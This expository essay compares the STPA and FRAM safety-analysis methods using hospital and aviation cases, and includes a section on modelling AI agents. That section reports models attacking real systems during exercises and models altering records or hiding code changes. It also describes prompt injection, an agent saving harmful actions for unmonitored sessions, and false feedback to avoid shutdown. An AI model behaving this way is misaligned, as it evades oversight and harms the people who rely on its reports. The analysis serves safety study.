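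The X-ray department example shows how much the two approaches can overlap. An STPA team defines the loss as harm to a patient from late treatment, and the hazard as an urgent finding not reported within an hour. The program controls the order of the worklist, the hospital's analyst controls the threshold, and a manager controls staffing. The team identifies three unsafe control actions: the program does not flag an urgent image, the analyst raises the threshold even though images of patients lying down score too low, and the manager releases a radiologist when one person cannot keep up. When the team asks why these decisions seemed reasonable, it finds that the analyst was watching the share of flagged images and heard nothing about staffing, while the manager did not see the expected wait. The team has found all three conditions behind the missed case, and could recommend the same alert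 and link between staffing and the threshold as the FRAM analyst did.

The two analyses would differ mostly in their peripheral findings. STPA would lead the team to consider dangers absent from the FRAM scenario, such as a radiologist who ignores a correct flag after too many false ones, or a warning that never reaches the ward. The FRAM analyst is more likely to notice what normally rescues a patient whose image has no flag, such as the short queue or the radiographer who telephones when a patient is struggling to breathe. Nobody designed these as safety controls, so an STPA team might leave them out of its diagram, and the hospital might later remove one without realising that it protected patients. A careful team could find all of these dangers and safeguards with either method.

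STPA can also examine problems beyond the machine and its immediate user. MIT summarises a September 2025 analysis in which Thomas, Leveson and colleagues examined health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including programs that help clinicians make decisions. The seven underlying problems they found included unused or delayed feedback, limited resources, and clinical rules with no owner.

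### Incomplete designs and human adaptation

The argument about methods reflects a disagreement about what designers can achieve, which the software blog Surfing Complexity describes fairly. Leveson holds that designers who rely on operators to adapt have not done their job of controlling hazards. Many resilience engineers answer that every design is incomplete and that operators will have to fill the gaps whether or not anyone planned for it. Investigators tend to notice these adaptations only when one has contributed to an accident.

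Leveson does not want to eliminate adaptation. In the hospital paper, she describes people as necessary for dealing with unexpected events and sets three conditions that a design must meet before they can do so. People must be able to detect that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to use it, and intervene. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators' skill could not make up for the loss of their instruments and the power they needed to act.

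Resilience engineers have good reason to accept these conditions. Provan, Woods and colleagues' "guided adaptability" already requires managers to help people adapt when a plan no longer covers the situation. The proposed button in the X-ray department would do this on a small scale by giving radiographers a better way to do something they were already doing informally.

The blog Surfing Complexity concludes that the real dispute is over how far anyone can predict the behaviour that emerges when a system's parts interact. It quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson writes that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". Her 2020 paper makes a similar claim but also says of today's complex systems that "we cannot anticipate or guard against unintended behavior". Leveson points out that air traffic controllers' throughput is an emergent property that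 engineers can calculate. It is much harder to foresee how a department will behave when a threshold, a staffing decision and an awkward X-ray coincide, and the resilience engineers' case is strongest for work of this kind.

### What evidence could settle

No experiment will show whether "model" should cover Hollnagel's four principles, whether describing a system counts as analysing it, or whether "safety" should mean the absence of losses or the ability to succeed. Hollnagel's *From Safety to Safely* (2026) still calls "few things going wrong" the conventional definition of safety, six years after Leveson denied that safety engineers think of it that way. Writers can avoid most of this dispute by defining "model", "analysis" and "safety" when they use them.

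The dispute about prediction could be tested. Before a system enters service, one team could analyze it with STPA and another with FRAM, given equal time and information, and each could list the dangerous scenarios it expects. Researchers could then compare both lists with the incidents that follow. Some studies have applied both methods to the same system, and others have measured how much FRAM analysts agree with each other, but neither kind of study shows by itself that an analysis prevents accidents.

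Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or related approaches reduce injuries, and he regards FRAM as the only new tool to come from them. He reasonably calls for field experiments with stated hypotheses and measured outcomes. His comparison with deep-sea fishing is much weaker. He treats skippers, who decide alone when conditions are too dangerous, as an example of resilience engineering, and notes that fatal incidents halve where formal safety structures exist. But a skipper whose decisions nobody monitors is not following Hollnagel's advice to monitor variability and damp it when it becomes dangerous.

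Leveson's approach needs the same kind of test. She cites aviation's very low accident rate, but aviation achieved much of it with what she calls standard safety engineering, which she lists separately from the newer Safety-III methods. Aviation's record is good evidence for looking for hazards in advance, but much less direct evidence that STPA works better than FRAM.

*A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2021) argues that the literature on all three approaches makes too little use of the concept of risk, which people need to decide which approach suits them. The X-ray department has this problem, because both methods can identify the patient lying down, the higher threshold and the absent radiologist, but neither estimates how often the three will coincide. A manager choosing between a second radiologist and a lower threshold would need estimates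 of that frequency, the harm caused by a three-hour delay and the time that extra flags would take.

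## How machine-learning models and AI agents are represented

The ranking program varied less than any other part of the X-ray department, and FRAM analysts generally expect this of machines. Hollnagel divides functions into human, organisational and technological, and classes most information technology as technological. He assumes that technological functions do not vary significantly, because engineers design them to be predictable. The International Civil Aviation Organization repeats this scheme in its guidance on FRAM, *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), and calls technological functions "relatively stable".

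The assumption is reasonable for a conventional tool. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) adds an automatic style checker to a FRAM model of code review, in which programmers check each other's changes. A style checker applies fixed rules, so an analyst can concentrate on the reviewers.

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, so FRAM's default assumption that technology is stable suits it much less well. Hollnagel would drop the default if there were reason to believe otherwise, and he says that the three categories of function are mainly a practical convenience. An analyst who describes a learned model as variable is therefore still using FRAM correctly, but has to work out how the model varies and over what period.

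### How a learned model's output varies

The most common source of variation is the input. Engineers usually test conventional software at the edges of its permitted inputs and assume that it behaves predictably in between. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that learned models can fail far from any edge a tester would think to check. In principle these failures are systematic, since the same model would misread the same image every time. But nobody can list the troublesome inputs in advance, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. People also can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult to predict which inputs will cause trouble. For example, the angled X-ray was precise enough for the radiologist but not for the program.

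Data shift happens more slowly, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to serve an older population and its images gradually stop resembling those in the training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, partly because it depends on the same training data. In Hollnagel's terms, data shift resembles organisational variability, which changes slowly but can become large.

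Changing a model's threshold or version can change its output even when the inputs stay the same. Raising the X-ray department's threshold from 70 to 75 removed flags without changing any scores. A new version can change all the scores. According to Adelard, retraining a model to correct one error affects its behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce other errors. A model may therefore be stable for six months and then change overnight. None of Hollnagel's three default patterns describes this kind of variability well.

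Language models can also give different outputs when run again on the same input. Adelard writes that AI components, like other software, consistently give the same output for the same input. This is fair for a fixed image classifier but wrong for many language-model services. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off random word selection wherever the provider allowed it, and repeated runs still differed. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as small rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling.

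### Choosing the functions

The simplest choice is to represent the model as one function, such as "rank worklist" in the X-ray example. This is enough to study what happens when the list is late or in the wrong order, but it does not help an analyst find out whether a poor list came from the model, the threshold or the screen.

Analysts can instead separate inference (running the trained model on a new case) from display and use. The X-ray department would then have "compute score", "show flag" and "read image". This division shows that the threshold can both damp and amplify variability. Scores of 20 and 74 look the same to a radiologist who sees only whether an image has a flag. Scores of 74 and 75 are almost identical, but an image scoring 74 goes to the end of the list and one scoring 75 goes to the top. The division also makes it easier to ask what radiologists do with a flag they distrust,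 but it makes the analysis larger. If each output can be in any of ten states, replacing one function with three raises the number of combinations from ten to 1,000.

Training, updating and threshold-setting can often be background functions. Hollnagel assumes that a written instruction stays constant while someone carries out a task, though the instruction may be wrong. People may revise it over a longer period, and an analyst interested in that period should study how they write and maintain it. Similarly, an analyst studying one afternoon can treat the trained model as fixed, but an analyst studying a year should bring updating into the foreground so as not to miss problems that begin with an update.

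The trained model could be a resource or a control, because Hollnagel lists software as a resource and algorithms as a control. It makes sense to enter the model as a resource when studying outages, which slow work down, and as a control when studying wrong answers, which misdirect the work.

A background function for training is also useful when one model checks another. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, warn that a language model that monitors an AI agent may share the agent's blind spots. A diagram with separate hexagons for the agent and the monitor makes them look independent. If both come from the same base model, a "train base model" function coupled to both would show their shared origin.

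### Treating an agent like a person

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching files, running commands or sending messages. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a coding agent inside an AI company and had to override FRAM's assumption of low variability. They say the agent's output varies quickly, widely and with the context, much as Hollnagel describes human performance. But the agent works at machine speed, and they think it lacks the social accountability and situational awareness that restrain people.

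An analyst who treats the agent as an adaptive performer needs to know what it does when a file is missing, an instruction is ambiguous or a command fails, whereas for a style checker it is enough to know the rules. Hollnagel would ask the people who do the work. An agent can also produce an answer, but that answer may not match what it does, so the analyst should look at logs and repeated runs.

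The human category also brings assumptions that do not fit AI agents. Hollnagel attributes human variability to factors such as fatigue, stress and peer pressure, and an analyst who applied this list to an AI agent would look for the wrong causes. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor traditionally technological. However, a new category may be unnecessary. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hill and Slater, 2024) describes software that lets analysts attach their own data and equations to each function. An analyst with measurements of a particular agent could use them directly, whatever the function's type.

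The table follows Carlucci and colleagues' specification of the coding agent, with examples of how each item might vary.

| Item | Aspect of the agent's function | Possible variation |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | Input | A short prompt omits a security requirement |
| Existing code, which gives the agent context | Input | Old comments describe the code wrongly |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Control | Nobody revises it after a model update |
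| Permissions and limits on the agent's working environment | Control | Temporary exceptions become permanent |
| Developer's approvals during the work | Control | The developer approves actions without reading them |
| Computing budget, file access and network access | Resource | The budget runs out before the agent has tested its changes |
| Session logs | Output, which monitoring receives as an input | The logs leave out some actions |

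In this model, the monitor reads the logs after a session and produces a risk score. The score is a control on the later function of accepting the code, so monitoring has no direct control over the agent. If the score arrives after a reviewer has accepted the change, it can help people discover a problem but cannot prevent it. A monitor that could interrupt the agent would need a coupling to the agent's control aspect, and the analyst would have to check whether its signal arrived in time.

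Context is the hardest item to classify. Code that the agent changes is clearly an input, while a manual that it consults is more like a resource. But a web page or document may contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and if the agent follows them, the document has acted as a control. Confusing an input with a control could matter more than most disagreements about labels, because a company may restrict who can edit the system prompt and still let its agent read documents that anyone could have written.

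### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. Each agent attempted every task five times. An agent's consistency score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeeded, and its overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

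Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order, and their computing use also varied. In FRAM's terms, the outputs varied in precision and probably in timing. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks over 24 months of model releases, and hardly at all on the general ones.

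The researchers also tested how agents responded to changing conditions. Most coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. They differed much more in how they handled five rewordings of the same request. A human colleague would usually ignore the difference between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which damps the variation. Some agents amplified it, succeeding with one wording and failing with another.

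An agent that fails a task all five times also gets a consistency score of 1, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the agent succeeds. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, but some of the difference may come from small models failing the same tasks every time. In FRAM terms, an agent that always fails a task has an imprecise output with no variability, and people working with it would soon learn not to give it that task.

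*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) evaluates small coding agents. One agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of 512 runs, and succeeded 103 times in the first session and 97 times in the second. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. The paper concludes that repeats rarely differ, but they did differ on 35 of the 45 tasks that the agent solved at least once. Although the total was stable, a developer who gives the agent a task it can solve would often be relying on luck. This variation matters more than the total in a FRAM analysis, because the next function receives one particular output and not the average.

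Models can be inconsistent on easy tasks as well as difficult ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, starts from the observation that leading models can still fail at things people consider simple or routine. It measures whether a model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts at a task and close variants of it, whereas many tests of difficult tasks give credit if a model succeeds at least once in several tries. Failures on easy tasks matter for FRAM because people are least likely to check an answer to an easy question.

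Analysts can use such tests to describe an agent's variability instead of guessing it from the agent's category. Repeating an identical task measures the variability that arises within the agent. Rewording the prompt shows how far the agent damps variation in its input, and making a tool fail shows how far it damps variation in a resource. The results apply only to the agent version and surrounding software tested. Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup for each set of tasks and acknowledge that another could give different results.

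### Whether agents make approximate adjustments

Hollnagel's approximate adjustments are responses to situations that instructions do not cover. Agents do something similar when they retry a failed command or find another source for a missing file. Nobody has written a rule for each of these cases, and the results are often good enough. Adjusting in this way is different from varying from run to run.

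Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their actions misaligned, but found that they were trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout and never hid what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop. This fits FRAM's picture of a performer working under conditions that its instructions did not cover. However, when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, one model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Many people would have treated that information as a reason to stop. The assessment covers only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often the same persistence helps an agent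 finish its work properly.

Hollnagel's principle also depends on people knowing what to expect from each other. He argues that in a stable workplace, one person's variability and another's adjustments come to match over time. For example, a nurse learns which doctor writes vague notes and calls that doctor to check. People can also learn how an agent tends to behave, but an update may suddenly change its behavior. The agent may not adjust to the people it works with unless someone adds what it needs to know about them to its instructions or stored notes. Language-model agents therefore fit the principle's account of coping with incomplete instructions better than its account of mutual expectations. An analyst can reasonably treat them as adaptive, but should not assume that the people around them will be able to compensate for their errors.

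### Strategic behaviour

FRAM assumes that performers are trying to do the work. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the method would no longer apply in its usual form if an agent deliberately changed its behaviour to evade monitoring. Anthropic has published case studies in which models pursued aims of their own against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. FRAM is no better suited to analysing fraud or sabotage by a human employee.

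Functional resonance explains harm by variations that happen to coincide, but an agent may be able to choose when it acts. Suppose that an agent does something harmful in one session out of 100 and that a monitor misses 5% of sessions. If the two are unrelated, a harmful session will escape the monitor about once in 2,000 sessions. An agent that could recognise the unmonitored sessions might save its harmful actions for those. The number of harmful sessions would be the same, but all of them would go undetected, twenty times as many as before. A FRAM diagram could still show that acceptance of the code depends on the monitor, but an analyst who treated the monitor's gaps as ordinary variability would badly underestimate the danger.

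STPA can accommodate this behaviour more easily because it starts from a loss and does not require the controlled process to cooperate. The STPA part of Carlucci and colleagues' study includes scenarios in which an agent gives false feedback or acts quickly to avoid an approaching shutdown, although the analyst still has to think of the particular deception.

Analysts can also find it hard to tell an approximate adjustment from an attack. An agent that uses a forbidden credential to finish its task may leave the same command in the log as one that is trying to escape oversight. Evidence that the agent concealed its actions, or took actions that do nothing for the assigned task, would be a reason to analyse the behaviour as an attack.

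## Accident reconstructions and operational studies in aviation

FRAM's early users worked mainly on aviation safety, and aviation still accounts for about a quarter of published FRAM studies, according to Reiser, Villani and Cardoso Junior (2023), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) on Aviation*. Many of the early studies reconstructed accidents, while more recent ones tend to assess future risks in ongoing work. The automation in the cases below followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the cases are relevant to AI only indirectly, through what people did when a display misled them, a warning was missing or a computer carried out an instruction nobody had checked.

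### The 2006 collision over the Amazon

On 29 September 2006, an Embraer Legacy executive jet flying north over the Amazon collided at 37,000 feet with a Boeing 737 flying south. All 154 people on the Boeing died. The damaged Legacy landed at an air force base.

*The use of Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in a mid-air collision* (de Carvalho, 2011) follows a set of slides, *Normal people in normal organizations* (Carvalho and Gomes, 2008). The slides present evidence from radio and radar records, flight recorder data, and statements by the controllers and a pilot. They group the functions into pilots' and controllers' work, flight plan preparation, collision detection equipment, and the design of that equipment and of the organisation. The 2011 reconstruction concentrates on how people monitored the flight.

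The trouble began with the flight plan, which the manufacturer had filed. This was normal for small jets, so the pilots had no need to study Brazil's airways. Under the plan, the Legacy would descend to 36,000 feet at Brasília because northbound traffic beyond that point used even-numbered levels. But the controller at the departure airport cleared the flight to its destination at 37,000 feet without saying where it should leave that altitude. The pilot later explained that plans and clearances often differ and crews fly the clearance. Nobody mentioned the planned descent on the radio. Carvalho and Gomes attribute this to the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, since each person could assume that someone else would deal with it later.

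At 15:55 the Legacy entered the northbound airway at the wrong altitude, and the controllers' display began to show the planned altitude of 36,000 feet. Seven minutes later the Legacy's transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to radar, stopped transmitting. This also disabled the collision avoidance system, so neither crew received a warning. Cockpit indications showed that the system was on standby, but the Irish Aviation Authority had cautioned in 2005 that busy pilots might not notice them.

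The controllers could still see the Legacy on primary radar, which works from reflected signals and estimates height poorly. One estimate rose from 33,400 to 37,200 feet in ten seconds while the aircraft was flying level, so a reading that disagreed with the flight plan was no cause for alarm. The controller on duty noticed the transponder data had gone, assumed the aircraft was following its plan, and told his replacement at 16:17 that it was at 36,000 feet. The replacement had misgivings and started calling the Legacy at 16:26. The crew started calling Brasília at 16:48 and tried nineteen times before the collision at 16:56. The radios worked, but the crew and controllers were mostly using different frequencies.

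Carvalho and Gomes report narrower preliminary findings from the official investigators, who found no record of the crew requesting a change of altitude or of the controllers instructing one. The investigators also found no fault in the transponder or the collision avoidance system and no sign that the pilots had deliberately switched anything off, so they turned to how the crew had operated the equipment. A congressional report added that the rules gave no basis for a partial clearance.

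De Carvalho concludes that limits on equipment, training, time and supervision produced the variability. De Carvalho also concludes that, although nothing had failed catastrophically, pilots, controllers and equipment together could not close the control loops for monitoring the flight. A controller closes a feedback loop by comparing an aircraft's actual altitude with the intended one and correcting the difference, and a feedforward loop by anticipating a needed change and ordering it in advance. Over Brasília, the feedforward loop stayed open because nobody ordered the descent. The feedback loop then opened too, because the planned altitude had replaced the measured one.

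An STPA or STAMP analysis could have reached that conclusion in almost the same words. The controller failed to give a necessary command, held a false model of the process, and had lost the feedback that would have corrected it. FRAM adds the claim that each step was ordinary, which explains why several competent people let it pass. But that claim needs evidence from other days. The pilot's remark about clearances and the controllers' calm about the missing transponder data provide a little. *Modeling activities in air traffic control systems*, a later model of the same accident, describes a gradual drift that had eroded the provider's defences. If so, the ordinary work was already unsafe, which fits Leveson's warning about learning from success.

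### The 1995 crash near Cali

American Airlines flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, after dark and two hours late when the controller offered a more direct approach to a different runway. The crew accepted, which left them little time to descend and find the new arrival route on their charts. By the time they found the route, they had passed Tulua, the radio beacon where it began. They decided to fly straight to the next beacon, Rozo. One pilot typed "R" into the flight management computer and executed the resulting route without cross-checking it. The computer had matched the letter to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned east into the mountains.

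Colombia's investigators blamed the crew for planning and flying the approach inadequately and using the automation poorly, and listed the computer's logic as a contributing factor. In *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hirose (2020) reanalysed the crash using Simmon's 1998 account. He modelled five functions: talking to air traffic control, reviewing the flight plan, identifying the approach course, descending, and entering the route into the computer. Each function had scores for working conditions such as available time and crew collaboration. All scores began at 100, and Hirose lowered some in five steps to represent what had gone wrong. A numerical extension of FRAM based on fuzzy logic then turned the scores into a probability that each function would fail.

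Hirose ran the five steps through many possible arrangements of the functions and reported two, one representing what the crew did and one that performed better. The table shows his results for entering the route, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Step | Crew's arrangement | Alternative arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 0.0016% | 0.0016% |
| Misunderstandings with air traffic control | 0.21% | 0.14% |
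| Runway change accepted without enough review | 0.20% | 0.14% |
| Pilot busy with the descent | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| Approach course identified under time pressure | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| "R" entered without a cross-check | 20% | 2.4% |

Hirose draws attention to the last row, where the plan review feeds only one other function in the alternative arrangement. He takes this to mean that a more explicit order of work would have made the procedure safer, which is plausible advice for a crew under pressure. However, he chose the alternative arrangement because its result was so different from the first, so the comparison cannot show how much the order of work usually matters.

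The middle rows are harder to explain with a theory of resonance. The hurried review, the busy descent and the time pressure barely changed the danger of entering the wrong route, although they are central to most explanations of the crew's mistake. The misunderstandings had already raised the failure probability of the other four functions in the crew's arrangement to between 2% and 3%, and it stayed there whatever happened next. The final jump came after Hirose set two conditions of route entry, crew collaboration and the quality of the computer's interface, to zero. He had put the mistake into the model, so its appearance in the results is not a discovery. Rerunning the simulation with each step left out in turn would better test whether the crash needed all five steps.

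An STPA team could identify the selection of the wrong beacon as a cause quite directly. It would record "crew executes a route towards high ground" as an unsafe control action and ask how that might happen. The order of beacons in the computer's list would be an obvious factor to examine. The analysis might reveal less about the order in which the crew should have done their other tasks.

### A missed approach at Oslo

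In *Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis*, Herrera and Woltjer (2009) applied STEP and FRAM to the same incident. A STEP (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting) chart has a row for each person or machine and a time scale along the top. Analysts place events on the chart, join them with arrows and mark the safety problems.

In February 2003, a Norwegian Air Shuttle Boeing 737 was approaching Oslo when controllers moved it to a parallel runway because its original runway needed sweeping. At 14:42:36 the approach controller asked the crew to change to the tower's radio frequency. They acknowledged but did not switch. Nineteen seconds later the glide slope, the radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, failed. The tower announced the failure on its own frequency, so the crew did not hear it. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots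 flew on by hand, descending at 2,200 feet per minute. At the lowest point they were 460 feet above the ground and 1,100 feet below the correct path. They had not noticed how low they were, and broke off the approach because they were still in cloud and drifting sideways.

The Norwegian investigation board's main explanation was that the pilots had an incorrect mental picture of the aircraft's position. It also criticised the cockpit display of the glide slope and the procedure for handing flights from one controller to the next. The STEP chart showed three safety problems: no contact between the aircraft and the tower, an uncoordinated change of roles between the pilots, and the unnoticed loss of height.

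Herrera and Woltjer described nineteen functions in their FRAM analysis. By asking about working conditions, they found things that were missing from the chart. Pilots had formal limits on accepting a late runway change, but tower controllers had none on requesting one. The delay in changing frequency fitted a normal pattern of interaction between pilots with very different experience. Herrera and Woltjer also proposed a new safeguard, in which the tower contacts the approach controller when an expected flight has not called.

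The comparison favours FRAM, but some of the extra findings may have come from conversations with participants rather than from FRAM's functions and couplings. Herrera and Woltjer built the STEP chart from the incident report, but had to interview controllers, pilots and investigators to answer FRAM's questions. Interviews and workshops for the whole study involved fifty people. FRAM arguably prompted these conversations, but only separate teams with the same access could show how much the method and the conversations each contributed. Herrera and Woltjer say that researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several incidents.

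Comparing FRAM with STEP is also a less demanding test than comparing it with STPA would have been. The new safeguard supplies a missing feedback link, since the tower could not tell that its warning had not reached the aircraft. STPA users routinely look for missing links of this kind, but they would be less likely to ask how a junior pilot behaves beside a senior one unless they had modeled the two as separate controllers.

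### What reconstructions leave out

A reconstruction depends on facts that other people collected with a different idea of how accidents happen. Investigators looking for errors and faulty equipment record those in detail and have less reason to ask how crews usually cope with a late runway change. Herrera and Woltjer found so little about variability in the incident report that they had to ask people about it. Hirose had only the published account, and most of his five steps take shortcomings from that account and recast them as poor working conditions.

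Analysts also know how the flight ended, so they can choose the functions that led to the crash and treat whatever happened there as significant. They then leave out other departures from routine on the same flight, which might have looked just as worrying beforehand. Reconstructions of road accidents have the same weakness, including those of the 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

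The lack of a comparison with uneventful flights matters even more. If unclear radio exchanges, late runway changes and skipped cross-checks each affected one landing in twenty, independently of each other, all three would coincide once in 8,000 landings. At an airport with twenty-five landings an hour, the combination would occur every 320 hours of operation, or about every three weeks. If no aircraft crashed there, the combination could not by itself explain a crash elsewhere, and it would be more useful to learn what had kept the other flights safe. None of the three reconstructions includes figures of this kind.

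ICAO recommends a similar remedy. It advises analysts to use FRAM after an event mainly to describe normal operations, and then to look for what made the outcome different. The data may already exist, since many airlines routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Reiser and colleagues describe a proposal to use such recordings to measure how touchdowns vary, replacing an analyst's judgement with observations. For the Amazon collision, even a count of how often Brasília's controllers had worked without transponder data would have been a good test of the claim that they considered it normal.

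### Normal work in cockpits and control centres

Studies of everyday operations avoid the problem of hindsight because they have no accident to explain. In a study published in 2019, Adriaensen and colleagues examined how an airliner's crew set their speeds. They treated the pilots and instruments as a joint cognitive system and, according to Reiser and colleagues' summary, followed information through the cockpit as it changed from one medium to another. For example, a pilot reads a landing speed from a table, says it aloud and sets a marker on the airspeed display. Adriaensen and colleagues also counted how many later functions depended on each function to find the critical couplings.

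Such a count indicates where a wrong speed would spread furthest. It does not show how often pilots catch the error on the way, and it changes if the analyst divides the work more finely. Tracing the speed from one medium to the next is probably more useful than the count, because each change of medium is a chance both to introduce a mistake and to notice one. An STPA team would trace the information that feeds a hazardous command, such as one that makes the aircraft fly too slowly, but might not record pilots' informal checks.

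More of the forward-looking studies are about air traffic control. Ferreira and Cañas, for example, used FRAM in 2019 to examine how foreseeable automation might change controllers' performance and behaviour. The most instructive case is an older one involving a simple alarm.

In the summer of 2008 Germany's air traffic provider, Deutsche Flugsicherung (DFS), was preparing to introduce a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts a controller when an aircraft is too close to the ground, or soon will be, or is leaving its approach path. DFS held seven workshops with controllers, computer specialists and safety experts to find the hazards. The team listed the possibility that controllers might rely on the warning and pay less attention to altitude. They dismissed it with the comment "This is not the way ATCOs [air traffic controllers] should operate", which describes work-as-imagined,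 although the question was about work-as-done.

Macchi (2010) analysed the same system with FRAM in his doctoral thesis, *A Resilience Engineering approach to the evaluation of performance variability*, which Hollnagel supervised. He modelled twelve functions of air traffic control, four of the warning system and five background functions such as managing procedures. He learned from interviews and observations at a DFS control centre that controllers often sent aircraft straight to a point near the runway instead of along the published route, which saved time for everyone. He used this normal practice rather than the official one in a scenario with two aircraft landing at Stuttgart.

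Macchi then assumed that someone had set up the warning incorrectly, so an alert never reached the controller's screen, and that the controller had cleared one aircraft to descend a little early. To work out the effect on monitoring, he scored the quality of its thirteen incoming aspects from −3 to +3 and took the median, which was +2. He interpreted this as monitoring that was on time and of acceptable quality.

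An earlier paper on the same scenario, *Resilience Engineering Approach to Safety Assessment* (Macchi, Hollnagel and Leonhard, 2009), made the same two assumptions but concluded that monitoring would be late, because a controller without the alert would notice the danger later than one who had it. This reasoning is more convincing than the median, which gives too little weight to a missing ground warning. Eleven of the thirteen scores were +2, and six of the thirteen could have been as bad as possible without changing the result.

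Macchi's claim that a traditional assessment could not have identified the risk he found is only partly true. The DFS list already included a supervisor who forgets to lift a suppression of the warning, and controllers who do not know where it is suppressed. It did not include the early clearance or any combination of hazards. DFS had also covered server crashes and hardware faults, which Macchi's method leaves out, and he recommends using the method alongside conventional reliability analysis. Other researchers later applied model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to a version of the same case.

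He is right to criticise DFS for dismissing over-reliance, but his own simulation doesn't include it either. It treats the alert as one more input to monitoring and doesn't represent a controller who checks altitudes less often once the warnings have proved dependable. A FRAM analyst could add this by making the alert's past performance a control on monitoring. An STPA analyst could find it by asking what a controller believes when the screen shows no alert, since the aircraft could be safe or the warning could be off. Neither method would show how large the effect is. To measure that, DFS would have had to record how often controllers checked altitudes before the warning was introduced and again some months afterwards.

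## Field studies of AI tools in hospitals and other workplaces

DFS assumed that controllers would work as they should. Researchers can avoid this mistake by studying how people work before anyone automates the job. In 2018, staff at an intensive care unit in the English Midlands wanted to know how automated and autonomous equipment could help with intravenous infusions. They worked with specialists in safety, health computing and human factors to model the work with FRAM.

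### Infusions in intensive care

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital unit with 20 beds and usually one nurse for each patient. Doctors write prescriptions on paper, and nurses program each pump with a rate, a time and a dose. The pumps contain a drug library with "soft" limits that nurses can override and "hard" limits that they cannot.

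The team met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019, walked through the process twice, and watched clinicians demonstrate the pumps and computer systems. All the authors were both investigators and participants, and the clinician most closely involved was a nurse. This gave the team detailed knowledge of why staff depart from procedures. But the findings are based mainly on what a few insiders knew about one unit, and the team acknowledges it could have consulted more people.

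The finished model has 38 functions. The team found most variability in ordering drugs, giving them and double-checking them.

Under the official procedure, a nurse works from a complete written prescription. In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and write it down after treating the patient, with a second nurse listening if the drug is high-risk. If an infusion is about to end while the doctor is busy, the nurse may also continue it, expecting a new order to follow. These adjustments give the nurse the extra task of making sure that the doctor eventually writes the prescription. In FRAM's terms, the prescription is normally a control on giving the drug, but in these cases the doctor writes it after the nurse has given the drug.

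Nurses can depart just as far from the procedure when giving the drugs. A very sick patient may need 10 to 20 infusions at a time but have only a few places where a line can enter a vein, and some drugs cannot share a line, so the nurse cannot follow every instruction as written. Nurses may run short infusions first, or run one faster than normal to make room for the next. They may also use an entry point that shows early signs of infection if delaying a vital drug would be worse. Furniss and colleagues doubt that a fixed order of priority could replace this judgement, since it sometimes makes sense to give a less important drug first if it is quick.

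For the double check, two nurses should check the infusion independently before it starts. In practice, they often check together, and they sometimes check afterwards or not at all. To check a colleague's infusion, a nurse has to leave their own patient, which conflicts with another policy. Nurses check more thoroughly when they feel uneasy, for example because the drug is unfamiliar or a colleague seems stressed. An experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug may get only a brief confirmation.

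Furniss and colleagues warn that a designer who worked from the official procedure might build a system that withholds a drug until a written prescription exists, which "could be disastrous in urgent cases". A specification based on the procedure would probably also treat the prescribed rate as fixed, although nurses sometimes exceed it to free a line, and a late start as an error, although the nurse may have delayed one drug to let a shorter infusion finish.

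Connecting the pump to the patient's electronic record would not solve the problem of verbal orders, because the pump would have no information about an order until someone entered it. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have made such connections.

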